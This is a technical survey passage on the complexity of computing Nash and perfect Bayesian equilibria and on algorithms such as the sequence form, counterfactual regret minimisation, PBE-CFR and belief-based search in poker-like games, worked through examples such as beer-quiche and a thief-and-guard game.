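An analyst often wants the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, or one that gives a player at least a certain amount. Finding either is NP-hard for two-player payoff tables. Computing every equilibrium payoff at every belief by backward induction is also NP-hard as the number of moves grows, because the stored entry for the last round at a belief of 1 would show whether an equilibrium with a given payoff exists.

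Asking for an equilibrium with a positive index is a milder request that also changes the complexity class. Equilibria of a two-player table usually have an index of +1 or −1. The indices add up to +1, so at least one equilibrium is positive. Positive equilibria are arguably more robust. For example, an analyst can make one the only equilibrium by adding strategies that are inferior replies to it. Each positive equilibrium is the end of a Lemke–Howson path, and each negative one is the start of a path.

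A solution to a PPAD problem can be either kind of point. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* that requiring a point of positive index makes the problem complete for PPADS, a class that contains PPAD and may be larger. Their theorem covers payoff tables in which every equilibrium is isolated. Signalling games typically don't meet this condition, because a range of replies to an unused move supports the same outcome, as in beer and quiche at a prior of 0.9.

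### Settling for an approximation

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives ε ≈ 0.3095 as the best guarantee from a polynomial-time algorithm for two players. In the beer-quiche game, where the informed player's payoffs range from 0 to 3, this would allow a gain of 0.93, almost the whole value of eating the preferred breakfast. The guarantee also covers only gains measured from the start of the game, so it does not restrict replies to moves of probability zero.

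Much better precision probably requires more than polynomial time. Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2016 that solving two-player tables to within an ε below some fixed value takes quasi-polynomial time, in which the exponent grows with the logarithm of the table's size. The proof assumes PPAD-ETH, the hypothesis that finding the end of a PPAD path takes nearly exponential time. Known algorithms come close to Rubinstein's bound. Deng and colleagues extend the result to every ε below 1, if the game has enough players.

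In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the related Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable takes exponential time. If the result holds, every lower bound that assumes ETH loses its premise. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so the result has no practical effect. The bounds for approximate equilibria also still stand. As Deng and colleagues explain, the savings in the exponent are small enough that the original wording of PPAD-ETH already allows for them.

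The hardness results for NP and PPAD still depend on unproved assumptions. If P equals NP, then PPAD problems also have polynomial-time algorithms, so a proof that computing equilibria takes more than polynomial time would also prove that P does not equal NP. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More*, after OpenAI had released solutions to 372 open problems, that none of them brings the P versus NP question closer to an answer.

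### Games described by their rules

A game can be described more briefly than by a tree or table if we list the possible states of the world, how moves change them and what each player observes. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* considers games of this kind in which the players never see the state. Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium without randomisation is PSPACE-hard, even when there are only two players, their roles are symmetric and the state changes deterministically.

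Private observations make the problem harder still, even when the two players share the same payoff. If each sees only part of a changing state, finding their best joint plan for a fixed number of rounds is NEXP-hard, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recounts from work by Bernstein and colleagues. Unlike the results for PPAD and NP, this result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption, because some problems in NEXP provably need more than polynomial time.

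An analyst can turn the players' problem into a single planner's problem. The planner sees only public information and chooses a prescription for each player in every round. A prescription assigns a move to each private record the player might have. With eight records and two moves there are 256 prescriptions, but with 262,144 records there are 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴. The conversion is exact, but it moves the exponential growth from the histories to the planner's options. If the game has no last round, no algorithm can solve every case.

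## Algorithms for larger games

When a full table over beliefs is out of reach, an analyst can fix one prior and work on the game tree directly, or solve only the part of the game near the current position. The main methods differ in what they need and in what kind of equilibrium they deliver:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence form | The whole tree | A Nash equilibrium, or a sequential equilibrium (and so a PBE) if the program forces small mistakes |
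| Symbolic computation | A very small tree | Every sequential equilibrium |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation | The whole tree | An approximate Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game |
| PBE-CFR | The whole tree | An approximate PBE, with a proof only for zero-sum games |
| Search with learned values | The rules, a trained network and the current belief | A move for the current position, from an approximate Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game |
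| Forward and backward passes | Linear rules with Gaussian noise | An approximate PBE in linear strategies |

### Sequences of moves instead of plans

In the two-night game between the thief and the guard, the guard has five information sets, one on the first night and one for each of the four ways that night can go. With two choices at each, the guard has 32 plans. The thief has ten information sets, five for each type, which gives 1,024 plans. A payoff table over plans would have 32,768 entries, although the game has only 32 endings.

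The sequence form avoids this waste by describing a strategy through sequences of the player's own moves. Each sequence's weight is the product of the probabilities that the strategy gives to its moves. The guard has 11 sequences, two for each information set and an empty one, and the thief has 21. With perfect recall, only one sequence of a player's own moves leads to each of that player's information sets. A list of weights therefore describes a strategy if no weight is negative, the empty sequence has weight 1, and at each information set the weights of the sequences that add one move there sum to the weight of the sequence that leads there.

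In equilibrium, for example, the guard leaves room 1 unwatched on the first night with probability 1/2. If the thief tried room 1, the guard leaves it unwatched again with probability 1/4. The sequence "unwatched, then unwatched again" has weight 1/8, and "unwatched, then watched" has weight 3/8. These weights sum to 1/2, and dividing 1/8 by 1/2 recovers the probability 1/4.

The probability of reaching an ending is the product of the chance probability, one of the thief's weights and one of the guard's. The expected payoff is therefore linear in each player's weights when the other's are fixed. It would not be linear in the move probabilities, because a player's probabilities from different rounds are multiplied together. In a zero-sum game, the largest payoff a player can guarantee can therefore be found by solving a linear program whose size is proportional to the size of the tree. In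 the ten-round game from the last section, the uninformed player has only 699,051 sequences.

With general payoffs, one player's loss need not be the other's gain, and a single linear program is not enough. In equilibrium, every sequence must either have weight zero or be as profitable as the best alternative, so its weight times its shortfall from that alternative must be zero. Finding weights that meet these conditions is a linear complementarity problem. In beer and quiche at a prior of 0.4, the strong type's quiche has a shortfall of 2 and weight zero, while the weak type uses both breakfasts and neither has a shortfall. Lemke's algorithm, which is related to Lemke–Howson, follows a path through such patterns of zero weights and zero shortfalls until all the conditions hold.

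These equations contain no beliefs. To choose a reply to beer, the uninformed player compares 0.4 × σ(beer | strong) with 0.6 × σ(beer | weak), without the division by the total probability of beer that made the stage problems nonlinear. But if neither type drinks beer, both products are zero and every reply to it counts as optimal. The result is therefore a Nash equilibrium that may contain empty threats.

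### Forced mistakes

Miltersen and Sørensen showed in 2006 how to repair this. They require each sequence in the program to have at least a small positive weight, so that play at every information set has a small effect on the payoff, and take the limit of the solutions as the minimum weight goes to zero. In one version, the minimum is ε for a sequence of one move, ε² for two moves, and so on.

In the version of the thief's game where the guard can fall asleep, the ordinary program allows the thief to try a random room on the night after the guard has slept, because an optimal guard never sleeps. If the guard must sleep on the first night with probability at least ε, trying a random room lowers the thief's expected payoff by ε/4, so it is no longer optimal. The limit of the solutions as ε goes to 0 is a sequential equilibrium, for the reason given in the existence proof, and its beliefs are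 the limits of the beliefs under small mistakes.

With general payoffs, the same device makes it possible to find a sequential equilibrium by solving the complementarity problem, though not in polynomial time. In the beer-quiche game with a prior probability of 0.9 that the informed player is strong, suppose each type must choose each breakfast with probability at least ε. If both types otherwise ate quiche, a player who drank beer would be strong with probability 0.9, so the uninformed player would not fight. The strong type would then switch to beer, which eliminates the equilibrium in which both types eat quiche.

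The beer equilibrium survives, as it did in the test for strategic stability. Other patterns of mistakes would keep the quiche equilibrium, which is also sequential. The choice of minimum weights affects which equilibrium the method returns.

The algorithm has to calculate the probability of each choice as the limit of a ratio of weights, because the limits of the weights themselves can leave the choice undetermined. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives a one-player example. A player either stops and earns 1, or continues and then chooses between a good move worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. With forced mistakes, "continue" has weight ε ÷ (1 + ε) and "continue, then good" has weight ε ÷ (1 + ε)². As ε goes to zero, both weights go to zero, so their limits do not determine the second choice. Their ratio goes to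 1, which correctly selects the good move.

Plugging in a small number for ε is also unsafe, because the solution may not be close to the limit. Ganzfried instead looks for a pattern of zero and nonzero variables that stays valid for every ε below some threshold, and then treats ε as a symbol. The guaranteed threshold is about 10⁻¹⁰ for a system of ten equations with the simplest possible coefficients, and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸⁹ for a hundred equations.

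The same example shows that it matters whose mistakes a player considers. A player who expects to make mistakes later strictly prefers to stop, because continuing is worth slightly less than 1. A player who considers only other people's mistakes is indifferent between stopping and continuing. Quasi-perfect equilibrium, which Miltersen and Sørensen computed in 2010, assumes that players consider only other people's mistakes. Ganzfried's algorithm also accounts for a player's own later mistakes and makes worse mistakes rarer, so three moves of different value at an information set have probabilities in the ratio 1 : ε : ε². Both stopping and continuing are consistent with sequential equilibrium.

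### What the new linear programming algorithm changes

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Linear programs could already be solved in polynomial time, but the earlier guarantee, which goes back to Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, allows more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the program have more digits (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit on operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

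For a zero-sum tree, the number of operations therefore depends on the size of the tree and not on the precision of the payoffs or the prior. This also helps when players are forced to make mistakes with a small probability ε. Writing down an ε of 10⁻¹⁸⁹ takes hundreds of digits, which no longer add operations, although each operation on such long numbers still takes longer.

The tree is still as large as before. With twenty rounds instead of ten, the game from the last section has about 2.2 trillion endings. The result also does not help with general payoffs, where the problem is not a linear program.

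### Solving for every equilibrium

The sequence form gives one equilibrium at a time. *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (Graf, Engesser and Nebel, 2024) shows how to compute an exact description of all the sequential equilibria of a game tree. The method writes the definition of sequential equilibrium as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities.

Let *m* be the belief after quiche that the opponent is strong, and *q* the probability of a fight. The uninformed player's reply is optimal exactly when

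- *q* × (2*m* − 1) ≤ 0
- (1 − *q*) × (1 − 2*m*) ≤ 0

Together these lines express the earlier rule that the player fights when the belief is below 1/2 and does not fight when it is above 1/2. Multiplying both sides of Bayes' rule by the denominator also turns it into a polynomial equation.

Kreps and Wilson's condition on beliefs is harder to write as polynomial conditions because it refers to infinite sequences of strategies. Graf and colleagues prove that a finite set of polynomial conditions can replace it. They then solve the system by cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides the space of unknowns into cells on which no polynomial changes sign. For the beer-quiche game with a prior of 0.9, the exact solution set includes both pooling outcomes and all the beliefs and replies that support each one.

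The running time of cylindrical algebraic decomposition can grow doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns. Beer and quiche has six unknowns (two move probabilities for each player and two beliefs), while the ten-round game has about 1.4 million. The method therefore suits textbook examples and checks on other algorithms. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) also finds all sequential equilibria of two small games, but by hand.

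For somewhat larger trees, Theodore Turocy proposed in 2010 a method that follows a path of equilibria in which players make errors but choose better moves more often than worse ones. As the errors vanish, the path approaches a sequential equilibrium. The method finds a single approximate solution and also works with general payoffs. Konicki and colleagues write that nobody has adequately established how well this and other earlier algorithms for refined equilibria scale.

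### Learning from regret

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, replaces the linear program with repeated simulated play. It stores only a few numbers for each move at each information set. A move's regret is the total payoff the player would have gained, over all iterations so far, by always choosing that move at that information set. In the next iteration, the player chooses each move with probability proportional to its regret, treating negative regrets as zero.

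In the market game, suppose all probabilities start at 1/2. A strong entrant expects 15 from entering, a weak one expects 10, and either gets 0 from staying out, so both have positive regret for entering. The incumbent, facing each type equally often, expects 30 from fighting and 50 from accommodating, so it has positive regret for accommodating. From the second iteration on, both types enter for certain and the incumbent accommodates. After *T* iterations, the average probability of entry is 1 − 1/(2*T*), which approaches 1, its value in the equilibrium where both types enter.

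In counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the strategies usually keep changing from one iteration to the next, and only their average settles down. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average approaches a Nash equilibrium, with an error at most proportional to 1/√*T* after *T* iterations. To get this result, CFR multiplies the regrets at each information set by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves lead there. This probability is called "counterfactual" because it leaves out the player's own earlier moves.

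The multiplication also explains why CFR does not find a PBE. If the guard stops falling asleep, the thief's regrets for situations where the guard is asleep are multiplied by zero, so the thief stops learning what to do in them.

### PBE-CFR

Konicki and colleagues changed CFR so that players keep learning everywhere. Their algorithm, PBE-CFR, takes a two-player tree and a number of iterations, and returns an assessment:

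1. Give every move at each information set the same probability, and every position in it the same belief.
2. Go through the tree and compute each player's expected payoff at every position under the current strategies.
3. At each information set, average the payoff of each move over the positions, weighted by the current beliefs, and add the difference from the current strategy's payoff to the regret for that move.
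4. Choose the next strategies from the regrets, as in CFR.
5. Update the beliefs. Use Bayes' rule at information sets that the new strategies reach. At the others, rank the positions by a plausibility order and give equal probability to the most plausible ones.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5. At the end, average the strategies at each information set and compute the beliefs that go with the average.

Each iteration takes time proportional to the number of positions in the tree times the square of the largest number of moves available at any position. The square comes from step 5, which compares used moves with unused ones. For the ten-round game, the product is about 4.2 million times 4. In the experiments, PBE-CFR took longer than CFR, but the running times were of the same order of magnitude.

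#### What the result satisfies

The equal probabilities in step 5 are a choice and can conflict with stricter definitions. Suppose that under the current strategies no firm enters the market, but a strong entrant would always advertise and a weak one would do so half the time. After an unexpected entry and an advertisement, both types are equally plausible, so step 5 gives each a probability of 1/2. But an incumbent that gave each type a probability of 1/2 after the entry, and then applied Bayes' rule to the advertisement, would give the strong type a probability of 2/3. Konicki and colleagues require Bayes' rule only at information sets that play reaches, so their definition allows the belief of 1/2, while Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions do not.

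With general payoffs, the rule of assigning equal probabilities can exclude every equilibrium. Suppose the uninformed player in beer and quiche earned 2 for leaving a strong opponent alone, so that it prefers to fight only if its belief that the opponent is strong is below 1/3. At a prior of 0.9, the only equilibria are still the two in which both types choose the same breakfast. Both require a belief of at most 1/3 after the other breakfast, but the rule sets it to 1/2.

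Konicki and colleagues prove that PBE-CFR converges in zero-sum games. After *T* iterations, the average regret at each information set is at most the range of payoffs times the number of moves, divided by √*T*. By the one-shot deviation principle, if regret is small at every information set, no player can gain much from a longer deviation.

One step of the proof looks weak. It treats as true by definition that the regret of the final averaged assessment is no larger than the average regret over the iterations. This works in ordinary CFR because the average strategy weights each iteration by how likely the player was to reach the information set, but PBE-CFR drops those weights. Suppose a firm enters and advertises in one iteration, and in the next stays out but would not advertise if it entered. The weighted average has the firm advertise whenever it enters, while the plain average has it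 advertise after only half of its entries. The firm's payoff under the plain average can therefore differ from its average payoff over the two iterations.

#### The experiments

The experiments measure the remaining regret directly, so they do not depend on the proof. The test games are abstract games related to the card game Goofspiel, with general payoffs and three or four rounds. In each round, chance draws an outcome that neither player sees, player 1 moves, and player 2 sees that move and replies. Konicki and colleagues tested about 1,200 models of the three-round game and 800 of the four-round game, and recorded the most a player could gain by changing one move at any information set.

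After 500 iterations, this worst regret averaged 0.0104 in the first group and 0.0113 in the second. After 5,000, it averaged 0.0073 and 0.0096, about a thousandth of the payoffs, which were of the order of 10. For a zero-sum game with a payoff range of 10 and four moves, the theorem would guarantee only an error of at most 0.57 after 5,000 iterations. But ten times as many iterations reduced the regret by only 30% in the first group and 15% in the second. An error proportional to 1/√*T* would have fallen by 68%, so it is unclear whether the regret goes to zero in these games.

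The games are also easier than those in which strategies and beliefs depend on each other, because neither player sees the chance outcome before moving, so no move can signal it. The results show that PBE-CFR is accurate and fast on trees with information sets of several positions, but they provide little evidence about how it performs when moves can signal.

Konicki and colleagues also used PBE-CFR inside a method for games that are too large to write down. It builds a small model of the game from simulations, solves it, trains a strong reply to the solution by reinforcement learning, adds the reply to the model and repeats. They tested whether solving for a PBE at each step leads to a better model than solving for a Nash equilibrium with CFR. Neither was clearly better over 25 trials in a bargaining game with private outside offers. The PBE mostly did better over five trials in a Goofspiel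 game.

Their explanation is that many information sets in the bargaining models contained just one position, where beliefs make no difference. That is plausible, but it also means that the only test in which the PBE did not help was the one with real private information.

### Looking a few moves ahead

CFR and PBE-CFR go through the whole tree, which is impossible for a game like no-limit poker. Chess programs avoid this by searching a few moves ahead and estimating the value of the positions they reach. With hidden information, the value of a position depends on the players' strategies. For example, on the second night of the thief's game, after an attempt on room 1, the rest of the game is worth 1 − *x*, where *x* is the probability that the thief tried the right room first. It can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

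Poker programs estimate values for beliefs. Their neural networks take as input the public history and a probability for every hand each player might hold, and they output an expected payoff for each hand. In Texas hold'em, each player has 1,326 possible hands. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out, a network that received only the public history would be estimating a value that is not well defined.

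At each decision, the program builds a game tree for the next few moves, with the current beliefs at the root and the network's estimates at the leaves. It solves this small game with a form of CFR, plays a move from the solution, updates the beliefs and repeats. This resembles the backward pass over beliefs, except that a network trained on many solved examples replaces the table, and the program solves games only for the beliefs that come up in play.

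The 2017 paper on DeepStack, a program that beat professional players at two-player no-limit hold'em, described the method. DeepStack did not need to know the opponent's strategy to continue play. Between decisions, it kept the probability of each hand it could hold and an upper bound on what each opposing hand could earn, much as the guard does in the dual game. In 2020 ReBeL learned its values entirely by playing against itself, and in 2023 Student of Games used one algorithm for poker, chess and Go.

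These programs are designed to find a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, and their guarantees hold only up to the errors of the network and the search. They do not return an assessment for the whole game, so their output is not a PBE, although re-solving at each new position avoids many bad replies to unexpected moves. The method also relies on the value being continuous in the beliefs. In the beer-quiche game, the informed player's payoff jumps at a belief of 1/2, where equilibrium play often leads, and a network that fits a smooth curve would be least accurate there.

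### Where this approach stands in 2026

Researchers have applied the method beyond poker, but only to games where a program can list the hidden possibilities. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) applies it to competitive Pokémon battles, where players move simultaneously, chance matters a lot, and the opponent's team configuration is hidden. The system started from ReBeL and ended up close to Student of Games, with a tree that grows during the search.

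To keep the beliefs small, *PokaiTrainer* assumes that the opponent knows the program's own hidden configuration. Only the opponent then has a type, and the program is the uninformed player. This is safe in a zero-sum game because a strategy does at least as well against an opponent who knows less as against one who knows more, but the program loses whatever it could gain from secrecy.

Programs cannot list every hidden state in card games with a large choice of decks. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) studies Legends of Code and Magic, a card-battle game made for AI competitions. A battle starts with about 2¹⁰¹ (2.5 × 10³⁰) possible hidden states, too many for a program to assign a probability to each. ByteRL, which won two competition tracks in 2022, used no search during play. A program trained specifically to exploit ByteRL later won about 90% of their games. Winning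 against ordinary opponents is therefore not evidence that a program is near an equilibrium.

A common alternative is to sample some of the possible hidden states and search as if each were the true one. *MAPLE* (2026) notes that uniform sampling often produces states far from the true one, which makes the evaluations inaccurate. Even with perfect samples, the search can overvalue a move because it can choose a different action in each state. In the earlier example, the incumbent can build a factory and then choose a luxury or a cheap product. At a belief of 1/2, the factory is worth 70. A search that solves each sampled state separately would pick the luxury product against a strong entrant, for 140, and the cheap one against a weak entrant, for 80, and would value the factory at 110. The incumbent cannot match its product to the entrant this way because it doesn't know the entrant's type.

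In a third approach, *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) uses a network that estimates the payoff for each combination of a few alternative strategies that the players might follow after the search ends. The search lets the players choose among these strategies, so it needs no beliefs at the positions where it stops, but its quality depends on which strategies are available. The paper explains that training a value function over beliefs instead would require a separate phase after learning the model of the game.

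### Alternating between beliefs and strategies

Another way to avoid the table is to guess the strategies, compute the beliefs forwards from them, compute new strategies backwards from those beliefs, and repeat until nothing changes. In beer and quiche, this procedure cycles forever when the prior probability of the strong type is 0.4. If both types drink beer, the uninformed player fights after either breakfast, so the weak type switches to quiche. Only the strong type then drinks beer, so the uninformed player stops fighting after beer, and the weak type switches back to it.

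Alternation can work when best replies change gradually with beliefs. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) uses it for zero-sum games with quadratic costs, in which a state changes linearly with the players' moves and Gaussian noise. In the paper's example, a pursuer and an evader each see only noisy measurements of their relative position, and neither sees the other's moves or measurements.

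Hidden moves again lead to an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs. Guan and colleagues avoid this by making the strong assumption that each player takes the other's estimate to be the same as its own. If the pursuer thinks the evader is ten metres away, it assumes the evader thinks so too. The paper also restricts each player to moves that are a fixed matrix times the current estimate.

The forward pass uses these matrices to compute the best rule for updating each player's estimate and the size of its errors. This rule depends on the strategy, unlike the rule for a single decision-maker, because each player has to predict the effect of the opponent's unseen moves. The backward pass uses the updating rules to compute new matrices, working from the last round to the first. The two passes alternate until the changes fall below a tolerance. The method needs no grid, because a mean and a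 covariance matrix describe a Gaussian belief, and the covariances can be computed before play begins.

Guan and colleagues have no proof that the alternation converges, but it converged in their experiments. They compared the resulting cost with that of an algorithm that allows beliefs about beliefs of any order. The difference was about 1% when both players had equally noisy measurements. When one player's measurements were nearly exact and the other's almost useless, it was 8% in one case and 4% in another.

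These percentages compare the costs of two equilibria. They do not measure how much a player could gain by deviating from the simplified strategy while the opponent keeps to it, which determines how close the result is to a PBE. The strategies sometimes differed substantially even where the costs were close. Linear strategies are also not optimal in general when the players have different information, so the output is an equilibrium among players who reason in a restricted way.
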